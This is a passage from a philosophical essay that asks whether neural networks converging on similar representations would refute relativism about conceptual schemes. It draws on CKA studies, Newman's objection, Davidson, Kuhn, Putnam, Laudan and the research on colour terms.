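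Usama and Chang tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They used 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and 800 problems divided equally among mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The main figures are averages over all 91 pairs of 14 models, and the two largest models served as a check. For each problem, they recorded the vectors at the last token of the question. They then divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could use the vectors to predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly.

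The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 in the layers after it. It fell by more than 0.40 for 89 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang conclude that models largely agree on how to encode a problem and disagree on how to turn the encoding into an answer. They also cite a proof by Braun and colleagues that two networks can have similar representations without behaving similarly, and vice versa.

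Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten solved. The difference was about the same for the two largest models. If models became alike by representing reality correctly, we would expect them to be most alike on the problems they solve.

The pattern depended on the subject, though. The gap in CKA between hard and easy problems was 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work alike because there are only a few correct ways to do it, whereas models can reach a right answer in science in many ways. They say they thought of this explanation after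 seeing the result.

To explain the general pattern, they propose that on hard problems models spread their attention evenly over the words of the question, which blurs the differences between them. Problems that fewer models solved did produce more diffuse attention in all six models they checked, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in absolute value. But these correlations do not show that diffuse attention made the models alike.

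These are raw CKA scores, without the shuffling correction, so they depend partly on the number of problems. If the vectors spread evenly over 100 directions, chance alone would give 100/200, or 0.50, on the 201 hard problems and 100/223, or 0.45, on the 224 easy ones. That difference is nearly as large as the reported one. The effect could even reverse the pattern in mathematics if most of the mathematics problems were hard for these models and most of the science problems were easy, because the smaller group in each subject would get the larger boost.

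Chance cannot explain everything, because neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584, and chance overlap is only about 0.02 for both groups. The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is less certain. Group size does not affect it, since both figures come from the same problems, but the study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. That is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the later part of the network, a figure that probably depends on how the study divided and matched the layers.

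Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a classifier on one model's vectors to predict whether that model would be right. It could predict another model's success 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the directions that carried this shared information, only 5.5% of answers changed on problems that most models had solved. Switching off a single attention head, one of the small components that pass information between words, changed as many as 63% of a model's answers.

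This is evidence that models can share similarities without relying on them, as in the example of the coloured neurons, but it is not yet evidence that they have different conceptual schemes. Two students can use the same concepts of force and mass, solve a problem by different routes and get different answers. The study counts against premise 3 only if having a concept includes drawing the right sort of inferences with it. Many philosophers think it does. On their view, part of having Copernicus's concept of a planet is inferring that a planet circles the Sun.

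### Newman's objection

Some defenders of convergence hold that the structure networks share is the structure of reality. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for claims of this kind in response to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related, and not about the parts themselves.

For any five things, some relation arranges them in a row. We can list the Sun, the Moon, the Earth, Mars and Venus in any order and define the relation as "comes next to in this list". Saying that such a relation exists therefore establishes only that there are at least five things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the problem comes from treating a relation as nothing more than a set of pairs, because every such set exists. Any collection with enough objects can therefore have any structure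 we like.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman concluded that, on Russell's view, "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", which means science could find out only how many things there are. *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013) states the point as a theorem. If a model represents the world whenever some relations in the world have the model's structure, then it represents the world if and only if the world has at least as many things as the model does.

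Alignment scores avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses both the items and the relation in advance. Picture 3 goes with caption 3, and the relation is the inner product of the vectors. If researchers could pair pictures with captions as they pleased and invent a new relation for each network, a perfect match would be easy to find but uninformative. With the pairing fixed, the 2024 study found a neighbour overlap of 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for shuffled captions, so it discovered something about the two networks.

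Huh and colleagues also avoid the objection when they describe what networks converge on, because they identify a relation in the world: how often events occur together within a fixed window of time. The objection applies to looser claims that a network has captured "the structure of reality", made without specifying which relation in reality the network's distances correspond to.

Philosophers have defended structural knowledge in similar ways. In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz (2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other have a certain structure, which tells us little more than how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between the objects, which tells us a great deal, though not which objects they are. Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?*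 that Newman does not show structural claims to be uninformative.

Another reply restricts the claim to natural relations, such as causal ones, which excludes relations like "comes next to in this list". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Demopoulos's objection that theories also make significant claims about relations that are not natural. The reply raises a different problem for premise 3. The argument from convergence is supposed to show that there is only one good way to divide up the world. If it has to assume that some relations are the natural ones, it assumes much of what a scheme relativist denies.

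In these experiments, people decided which caption belongs to which picture. Networks can recover some of the pairing without these labels. Ramidi and Scharp report that the method of Schnaus and colleagues, which uses only the distances inside each network, correctly classified 51.1% of pictures in ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. In another study they review, by Aho and colleagues, a program learned to pair some words with pictures and was then tested on matching two new words with two new pictures. It was right about 80% of the time after learning 21 pairs and about 90% after learning 83.

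These results show that a sufficiently irregular structure can be aligned with another in only a few ways, much as a jagged coastline on one map fits only one coastline on another. But they concern which items correspond, not where one category ends and the next begins.

### What the categories refer to

In machine learning, a representation is a vector that helps a network learn, while in the philosophy of mind it is something that can be about an object and can be right or wrong about it. Landau and Keren argue that claims about convergence shift from the engineering sense to the philosophical one. Agreement between two sets of vectors is a fact about representations in the engineering sense. Premise 3 is about categories that refer to things, so it needs representations in the philosophical sense, and alignment scores alone cannot show that models have them.

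Williams offers an account of what else representation requires. On a popular family of theories, a structure inside a system represents a structure outside it if the two correspond and the system succeeds at some task because they do. Correspondence alone is not enough, because it can arise by coincidence. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the frog would not represent the asteroids, because the match does not help it catch flies.

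This requirement raises a difficulty for models that have processed only text. Williams considers Abdou and colleagues' finding that language models arrange colour words roughly as people arrange colours. The models may be using a match between their vectors and the way people write about colours. The match with the colours themselves would then be a side effect, since people write about colours in ways that reflect how the colours look.

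What a model represents therefore depends on what counts as success for it. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams proposes looking at the model's training to settle which task it has. Training to predict the next word rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Later training on people's ratings rewards answers partly for what they mean.

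If that is right, two models could have nearly the same similarity structure but differ in what their categories are about. Engineers could further train a text-predicting model on ratings while barely changing the distances between its vectors. The vectors for "Warsaw" and "Poland" would then go from tracking how people use two words to tracking a city and a country. This example depends on a theory of representation that Williams adopts for the sake of argument, and on the further training leaving the structure mostly intact. But any theory on which history or use helps determine meaning will have a similar consequence, because a table of distances contains neither.

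Ramidi and Scharp are friendlier to the idea that a shared structure carries meaning, since they hold that the information in a vector lies entirely in its relations to other vectors. They separate five claims that are easy to run together:

- Different networks share a structure.
- The amount of shared structure is growing.
- The shared structure is accurate.
- Its accuracy is growing.
- It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

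They accept only that networks share a structure. They take no position on growth or accuracy, and they reject the claim about fundamental reality. They attribute all five claims to Huh and colleagues, but they base the last attribution mainly on the allegory of the cave, and Huh and colleagues can be read more modestly.

Against the claim about fundamental reality, they point out that a shared structure includes many words that do not seem to describe the world, such as "if" and "and". It also includes ways of talking that depend on a choice of measure. For example, a rise from 5°C to 10°C doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 41 to 50, so "twice as hot" can be true on one scale and false on the other. They add that many everyday words might need definitions as artificial as that of "grue" if we had to define them in terms of whatever is fundamental.

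They offer instead an account of meaning without Platonism. On their view, human experience makes texts and pictures share a structure, and it also gives the vectors their meaning. Some vectors are about dogs because dogs played the right part in producing the photographs and descriptions. Words such as "if" don't need objects of their own, because they get their meaning from their place in a system that people made through that experience.

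This account explains how networks trained on human records could share both a structure and a meaning, but it also implies that the structure isn't what makes the vectors about dogs. If a network on another planet had the same table of distances but got it from experience of different creatures, its vectors would be about those creatures. Ramidi and Scharp's reply to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller also suggests this. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages passing between two islands, though it has never seen the coconuts they mention. Ramidi and Scharp reply that the octopus could find out what "coconut" refers to by matching the structure of the messages with the structure of pictures from a camera. But this works only if the octopus already knows what the pictures show. Shared structure would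 let it carry reference over from one set of vectors to another, but something else has to provide the reference first.

### Human practice and overlapping worlds

*Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging and that similarity tables measure this well, but it argues that the models converge on how people use words and pictures rather than on an ideal object. In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a word's meaning usually lies in its use, and that the things a word covers may have no single feature in common. Board games, card games and ball games, for example, resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. On this reading, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and images and text agree because people use words and pictures together in a physical world that limits what works.

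This reading comes closest to rescuing premise 3. If categories just are patterns of use, it is natural to say that two models that have learned the same patterns have the same categories. But this makes the conclusion much weaker. *Reality and Practice* describes the shared structure as a snapshot of a practice that keeps changing. In 2006, for example, astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. A model trained on text from before the vote and one trained on text from after it could classify Pluto differently without either misrepresenting the practice it learned from. Models would share a scheme if they learned from the same people at about the same time, but a community with different practices could produce machines with a different scheme.

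Text also conveys only part of how people use words. People use the word "planet" when they aim telescopes and plan space missions as well as when they write. A model trained on text learns the written traces of these activities, so it may learn which words go together without learning everything people do with them. The reading also applies less well to networks trained on satellite images or pictures of cells, because human practice shaped the instruments but not the forests or the proteins.

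Koepke and colleagues use Wittgenstein for a nearly opposite purpose. They quote his remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it, and take him to mean that a lion's goals and perceptions are too unlike ours. They see the same idea in von Uexküll's *Umwelt*, the perceptual world peculiar to a species, and in the psychologist James Gibson's view that what an animal perceives depends on what it can do. Vision and language models, they argue, have worlds that share broad categories but not the detail within them. On this view, a score comparing the two measures how well one model's representation translates into the other's, "not progress toward a common form".

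The comparison fits the measurements better than the picture of a single reality behind the shadows, but it does not show that the models have different conceptual schemes. An *Umwelt* is what a creature can perceive, while a conceptual scheme is how a thinker sorts things and states facts about them. A tick responds to warmth without having a concept of a mammal. Thinkers who perceive the world very differently can also share categories. Someone blind from birth and someone with normal sight will probably find different pairs of dogs alike, since one goes by touch and sound and the other mostly by appearance, yet they can agree on which animals are dogs.

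Perfect alignment is therefore not necessary for a shared scheme, and the planets example shows that it is not sufficient either. The blind and the sighted speaker agree partly because they talk to each other and correct each other's mistakes. Two networks that have never interacted cannot do this, so any agreement about where "dog" ends has to come from the people who labelled their data, or from gaps in the structure wide enough that both networks draw the boundary there.

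## Would convergence refute relativism about conceptual schemes?

Suppose that researchers trained networks of every design on every kind of data, and that all the large ones ended up with the same similarity structure. Suppose they also drew the same boundaries, so that they agreed about exactly which animals are dogs and which bodies are planets. The evidence falls far short of this. But even if all of it were true, a relativist would not have to give up, because relativism combines several claims and convergence bears on them differently:

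- The descriptive thesis: different conceptual schemes exist.
- The modal thesis: different conceptual schemes are possible, whether or not any exist. (Philosophers call claims about what is possible or necessary "modal".)
- The normative thesis: no conceptual scheme is uniquely correct.

Anything that exists is possible, so the descriptive thesis implies the modal one. Scheme relativism needs the modal and normative theses but not the descriptive one. If every country switched to driving on the left, there would be only one rule of the road, but driving on the right would still be possible and no less correct.

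Full convergence would refute the descriptive thesis for large networks but not for small ones, which can still differ under the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues write that "each weak model is weak in its own way". An opponent of relativism could reply that the small networks are mistaken. That reply doesn't work for people, because Latin and English speakers sorted uncles differently and neither group was mistaken. Different schemes would therefore still exist, though perhaps not among the best machines.

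Refuting relativism itself requires refuting the modal thesis or the normative one. The best-known argument against the modal thesis does not rely on evidence about anyone's representations.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. Speakers of different languages can therefore share a scheme, and two people have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. The failure could be total or partial, and Davidson argues that neither kind gives a clear sense to the idea of different schemes.

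Davidson considers a quick argument against the possibility of total failure of translation. Anything that showed that we could not interpret a creature's noises would equally show that the noises were not speech. He thinks this is true, but he declines to rely on it because he does not want to make translatability the test of a language by decree. He also considers an objection. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and if they told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly.

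The relativist therefore needs a way to tell whether something is a language without appealing to translation. The usual proposal is that a language stands in a certain relation to a reality or experience that all schemes share. Davidson finds two metaphors for this relation in the literature: a scheme organises reality or experience, or it fits reality or experience.

We organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and nobody would know how to organise the closet itself while leaving its contents alone. Organising the world likewise means arranging the things in it, so two languages that organise the same world must already pick out many of the same things. Against that background we can understand a local failure of translation, such as a word in one language with no counterpart in the other, but not a total failure. The same problem arises if languages organise experience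 instead, because we have to divide experience into events, such as losing a button or feeling warm, before anyone can organise it.

Fitting applies to whole sentences, which can agree or disagree with the evidence. A theory might fit all the evidence collected so far and still be false. But Davidson argues that for a theory to fit all possible evidence is for it to be true. A different scheme would then be one that is largely true but not translatable.

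He rejects this description because we don't understand truth independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a certain kind of statement for each of its sentences. For German, one such statement is "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German sentence into English. So to describe what it takes for a foreign sentence to be true, we have to translate it.

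### Partial failure and charity

Partial failure of translation looks more promising for the relativist, because the part that two languages share could reveal where they differ. Davidson's example is a companion who sees a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but the smaller mast is in a different place. The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may have seen it correctly and use the word "yawl" for ketches. The remark alone does not show which, because what people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe.

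An interpreter of an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are right about most things, and match their sentences with ones the interpreter takes to be true. This is the principle of charity. Davidson says interpreters must follow it, since without it there would be nothing to interpret. When a disagreement remains, the interpreter can attribute it to a difference in beliefs or in concepts, and no evidence forces the choice.

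The problem also arises with machines. Suppose an image network labels every bench "chair". It may have the ordinary category of chairs and mistake benches for chairs, or it may have a wider category that covers both. Testing it on stools and sofas might make one description more convenient, but according to Davidson, there would be no further fact about which is right.

### Two consequences for the argument from convergence

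If Davidson's argument succeeds, nobody could show that machines have radically different conceptual schemes, whether the neighbour overlap between their representations was 0.16 or 0.99. An opponent of relativism would therefore not need premise 1, premise 2 or any evidence from neural networks.

The argument also means that the opponent cannot claim that all machines share one scheme. Davidson adds that if we cannot make sense of saying that schemes are different, "neither can we intelligibly say that they are one". In *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content?*, Thompson (1991) quotes a similar remark from another of Davidson's essays, that calling our scheme the only one suggests we know what it would be like for there to be more.

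The two arguments therefore do not support each other, and an opponent of relativism has to choose between them. The argument from convergence treats different schemes as a real possibility that the evidence makes unlikely, while Davidson denies that anyone has described such a possibility. Premise 3 also relies on the idea of sharing a scheme, which he thinks is no clearer than the idea of differing in one.

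Davidson's argument also rules out less than it first appears to. He accepts that one language may have simple words for things that another has no simple word for. If a conceptual scheme is a system of categories by which a thinker sorts the world, the Latin and English words for uncles belong to different schemes, and he doesn't dispute the example. He would only say that such differences are too local, and too close to differences of opinion, to support relativism. His argument is strongest against radical relativists, who expect communication to break down completely.

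The argument does not transfer neatly to networks either. Language models write ordinary English, so by Davidson's test we have no sign of a scheme other than ours. A network that only takes images produces no sentences to translate, so on his view it has no scheme to compare. Gyges takes methods that convert one network's vectors into another's as evidence of a single map, but these methods match positions among vectors, whereas an interpreter matches sentences by what would make them true.

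### Is a scheme a set of true sentences?

Wang argues that Davidson refutes only one notion of a conceptual scheme, which Wang calls Quinean after W. V. Quine. On this notion, a scheme is a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true, and schemes differ when their speakers disagree about the truth of many important sentences. Wang thinks this confuses a scheme with a body of beliefs, and that a scheme instead determines which sentences can be true or false.

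Wang's main example is a traditional Chinese physician who says that an excess of yin in the spleen makes it painful. Traditional Chinese medicine attributes disease to a loss of balance between yin and yang. According to Wang, a physician trained in Western medicine neither asserts nor denies this diagnosis, because she can't see what would make it true or false. If rival schemes differ in this way, then "largely true but not translatable" is the wrong description of one, because many of its central sentences would be neither true nor false from our point of view.

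The example is only partly convincing. The Western physician could say that yin does not exist and that the diagnosis is therefore false, just as a chemist would say that burning wood does not release phlogiston. She also understands that the diagnosis is about a spleen, a pain and its cause, which is the kind of common background that Davidson says a disagreement needs. But differing over which questions make sense is still distinct from giving opposite answers to the same question, and it is worth naming.

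Wang also rejects the assumption that schemes must organise raw material untouched by concepts. In his view, the material they have in common is ordinary experience, which already contains flowers, tables and other people. Evolution gave all humans a basic set of concepts, such as that of an object that stays the same over time, and cultures and sciences build different schemes on top of these.

Networks' representations are most alike for broad categories of everyday things, such as dogs and cars, where a relativist of Wang's kind expects agreement. Pictures from Wikipedia and their captions are therefore a poor place to look for the differences he cares about. A fairer test would train networks separately on Chinese and Western medical writing and check whether they place the same illnesses close together.

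### Learning a language without translating it

Davidson teases Kuhn for describing past science so well in modern English, which suggests that the old ideas can be translated. Melogno (2020) explains that Kuhn introduced a distinction between interpretation and translation in 1983 partly to answer this. A historian who makes sense of an old text has learned its language, as an anthropologist might learn the language of a remote community. Kuhn (1990) writes in *The Road Since Structure* that this process "produces bilinguals, not translators".

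Kuhn argues that two words for kinds of things can apply to the same thing only if one kind includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". When Europeans came across the duck-billed platypus, they had to revise part of their classification because they couldn't just file it under two existing kinds. Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's planets overlap, but neither group contains the other, so Kuhn concludes that one vocabulary can't hold both as kinds.

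He also gives an everyday example from the linguist John Lyons. The right French word for the mat in "the cat sat on the mat" may be *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette*, depending on what the cat is sitting on. No single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where the English one is. Listing all three words doesn't help, because *tapis* also covers carpets.

Yates, in *Are there Alternative Conceptual Frameworks?*, quotes Kuhn as saying that most terms keep their meaning from one theory to the next, and that translation between incommensurable theories fails only for a small group of connected terms. Kuhn took the word "incommensurable" from geometry. In a right-angled triangle with two equal sides, no unit fits a whole number of times into both the long side and a short side, but we can compare their lengths as precisely as we like. Yates uses this against Davidson, who treats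 incommensurable theories as impossible to compare.

A modern astronomer could answer that a Ptolemaic planet is a body that wanders against the fixed stars, and this phrase picks out exactly the right bodies. Kuhn replies that people can add an older term to a modern vocabulary only if they keep it separate and reserve it for a special purpose. The astronomer uses "Ptolemaic planet" when she talks about Ptolemy, but she doesn't use it to explain anything she sees through a telescope.

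Davidson seems to be right about translation in the case of the planets, because one short phrase is enough to translate between Ptolemy's use of "planet" and Copernicus's. But it does not follow that they shared a scheme. They shared one if schemes are sets of languages that translate into one another, but had two if a scheme is the system of categories a thinker sorts by, even though each could have explained his system to the other. The dispute is partly over the word "scheme", and the relativist can accept that translation is possible without giving up much else.

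Large language models may be bilingual in Kuhn's sense. A model trained on texts from many centuries has to predict how an ancient or a modern astronomer would continue a passage about planets, and a better model should predict both more accurately. If such models are becoming alike, they may be converging on the same collection of schemes, which would hardly show that there is only one scheme.

Kuhn offers some support for premise 3. He says two people can use a group of connected terms in the same way even if the terms are organised differently in their minds. He compares them to people whose maps of the United States use different coordinates. They give different numbers for Chicago but locate the same city, as long as the maps preserve the relative distances. This is close to the idea behind comparing similarity structures, and it implies that a mismatch of structure is a good sign of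 a different vocabulary. It is less clear that a matching structure is a good sign of the same vocabulary, since Kuhn's vocabularies also include rules about which kinds may overlap, and distances do not record those rules.

### Three objects or seven?

An example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam challenges the idea of one correct description, even when translation is easy. Imagine a world that contains only three individuals, a, b and c. One person counts three objects. Another follows a logic in which any two or more things together also make up an object, called their sum. This person counts seven: a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c. In general, n individuals give 2ⁿ − 1 objects.

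Suppose the three individuals are lamps that flash on and off, and both people keep complete records. The second record has seven columns, but anyone can work out the extra four from the first three. For example, a+b is fully lit exactly when a and b are both lit. The two people make the same predictions. If they trained networks on photographs of the lamps, the photographs would be the same, and so would every statistic about which photographs occur together. They would still disagree about how many objects there are.

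The obvious reply is that the two people disagree only about the word "object". The second person's sentence "There are seven objects" translates into the first person's language as "There are seven ways to choose one or more individuals", so Davidson would not call this a difference of schemes. I think this reply is at least partly right, because translating between the two languages is trivial.

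But convergence does not support the belief that there is exactly one true and complete description of the world. Thompson explains that Putnam called this belief metaphysical realism and rejected it. He replaced it with internal realism, the view that asking which objects the world consists of makes sense only within some description of it. A metaphysical realist has to say whether sums exist, and no record of the lamps could settle this. Gyges's claim that "there is only one true map" raises the same question, which even perfect alignment between two networks would not settle.

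Thompson doubts that Putnam was entitled to claim that there are many conceptual schemes, because Putnam also accepted a principle of charity, on which we can understand other people only if we credit them with our concepts. That seems to imply that all people share one scheme and differ only in their theories. The lamps example survives this criticism, but it supports only a mild version of the normative thesis, and many people will see the two counts as merely different notations.

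### When everyone agrees on a false theory

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan 1981) divides this view into several claims, including that theories in the mature sciences are approximately true, that later theories are closer to the truth than earlier ones, and that the terms in these theories refer to things that exist. The main argument for these claims is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. The parallel argument about machines is that capable networks resemble one another because they are all approaching an accurate picture of reality.

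Laudan replies that a theory can refer to real things and still fail, or succeed without referring to anything real. Atoms exist, but the atomic theory of eighteenth-century chemists was so unsuccessful that most of them abandoned it. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years before geologists accepted a modified version. Among the successful theories about things that do not exist was one from the 1830s and 1840s, in which physicists explained the attraction between opposite charges by an electrical fluid that gathers on the surfaces of bodies. Laudan gives a longer list of such theories, and the philosopher Psillos reports him saying that it could be extended "ad nauseam".

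Suppose twenty laboratories each trained language models on everything published in Europe up to 1840 and tested them on the physics exams of the time. Larger models would score higher, and their representations would probably grow more alike. All of them would place "electricity" near "fluid", and "light" near "aether", the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light waves. The aether does not exist, but the models would be just as likely to agree if it did, so their agreement is no evidence either way. Today's models have learned from the texts of another era, which presumably also contain mistakes.

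The thought experiment applies most strongly to models that learn from text alone. A network that learned from recordings of experiments might not reproduce the errors in the textbooks, although people would still have chosen the experiments. Realists also have replies to Laudan. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg argue in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing. Vickers (2013) describes other realists who look for the parts of a false theory that produced its success and argue that those parts were roughly true. For example, the French physicist Augustin Fresnel believed in the aether, but his equations for how much light a surface reflects are still in use.

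Stanford (2003) calls such successes Pyrrhic victories. One difficulty is that it is much harder to pick out the sound parts of our own theories than those of Fresnel's, which we can now compare with a better one. Vickers therefore looks for a way to identify some of the sound parts of current theories in advance.

Even if the realists are right in this dispute, that does not establish what the argument from convergence needs. Fresnel's equations survived the loss of the category "aether." If structure is what lasts through scientific change, then successive schemes can differ while agreeing on structure.

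Kuhn goes further and denies that science is heading towards anything. He compares it to biological evolution, which moves away from earlier forms without aiming at a final one. After a scientific revolution there are usually more specialities than before, each with a vocabulary that differs in places from its neighbours'. He came to think, reluctantly, that more powerful tools for understanding require this division. If he is right, scientists' categories multiply as they learn more, even though scientists are capable learners who study one world.

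### A precedent: words for colours

People have argued before that agreement refutes relativism. In the 1950s and 1960s, textbooks often used colour words as their main example of relativism, on the grounds that the spectrum is continuous and each language divides it arbitrarily. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay tested this with speakers of 20 languages. They showed each speaker 329 coloured chips and asked, for every basic colour word, which chips it covered and which were the best examples of it.

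Speakers of different languages chose much the same shades as the best examples of their basic colour words. Berlin and Kay concluded that languages draw these words from a common stock of eleven categories. Using written sources on 78 more languages, they also argued that languages add the categories in a roughly fixed order, starting with dark and light, then red. The boundaries between categories varied a good deal, even when the same speaker drew them on different occasions. Two networks could similarly represent the same items as close together but differ about where one category ends.

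Critics pointed out that most of the speakers lived around San Francisco and also knew English, and that most languages were represented by one person. The linguistic anthropologist John Lucy objected that if the chips differ only in colour, any word used to describe them will look like a colour word. In Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, the main words of this kind also distinguish fresh, moist things from dry ones, a difference the chips cannot show. In 2000 Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff reported that the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea have no separate words for green and blue but do have a colour boundary that English lacks. Berinmo and English speakers each told colours apart better when the colours fell on opposite sides of a boundary in their own language.

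Some of the agreement survived these criticisms. When Kay and Terry Regier analysed data from 110 unwritten languages in 2003, the centres of the colour categories still clustered far more than chance would predict. In 1978 Kay and Chad McDaniel had attributed the common categories to human physiology, since people have the same three kinds of colour receptor and process the signals from them in the same way. Many birds have a fourth kind of receptor, sensitive to violet or ultraviolet light. Even complete agreement among humans would therefore be little evidence of how a bird with a language would name colours.

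Wang still cites colour as the best-known case of people who presumably see the same samples in the same way but classify them differently. The research has not settled that dispute, but it weakened the claim that languages divide up colours arbitrarily. It did not affect the modal thesis, because everyone in the study had human eyes. A similar limit applies to networks that learn from pictures taken with cameras built for human eyes.

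### From today's models to all possible learners

Premise 4 moves from the learners we have examined to capable learners in general, a step that the colour research could not justify. Sampling is a weak basis for it. The 204 pairs that Gröger and colleagues compared came from 29 networks. Suppose that 29 learners drawn at random from all possible learners had the same scheme. If one possible learner in ten had a different scheme, the chance of missing them all would be 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. The result would make it unlikely that more than a tenth of possible learners were different, but the modal thesis is true if even one is.

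Nobody can draw a random sample of possible learners, and existing networks are nothing like one, since researchers often imitate human reasoning and build for the same hardware. Huh and colleagues also exempt special-purpose systems from their hypothesis, and animals suggest how far such systems can differ from us. Yates mentions a frog that thrives on live insects but starves among dead ones, because its visual system responds to small moving things. Frogs do not state facts, so the frog's way of sorting the world isn't a rival scheme in the full sense, but it works and we do not share it.

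A proof would be better evidence than a sample, but every existing theorem about convergence has conditions, and an engineer could build a learner that does not meet them. The proof by Huh and colleagues, for example, assumes that recordings are one-to-one. To refute the modal thesis, a theorem would have to show that only one set of categories meets a standard of success that does not already favour any one set. No existing result does this.

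The defender could restrict premise 4 to learners that have unlimited data of every kind and are good at every task. This makes the premise more plausible, but it risks becoming circular if "every task" means every task that people have thought of setting. The tasks would also include predicting what ancient and modern astronomers write, and a learner would do better at this by mastering both schemes.

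Full convergence would still be some evidence about which machines are possible in practice. If engineers repeatedly tried and failed to build capable machines with unfamiliar categories, we would have good reason to think that such machines are hard for us to make. This would not show that they are impossible, but the difficulty may be what matters to people who have to work with the machines.

So the modal thesis would survive full convergence, and premise 4 fails unless there is a proof of the right kind. The descriptive thesis would be false of the most capable networks but true of people. As for the normative thesis, Thompson, following Ian Hacking, points out that the number and kinds of objects in the world could be fixed and still depend on the mind, if all minds had to organise things in the same way. Relativism would then be false, because there would be no rival schemes, but the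 one scheme would reflect how learners work and would not show that reality itself is divided up that way.
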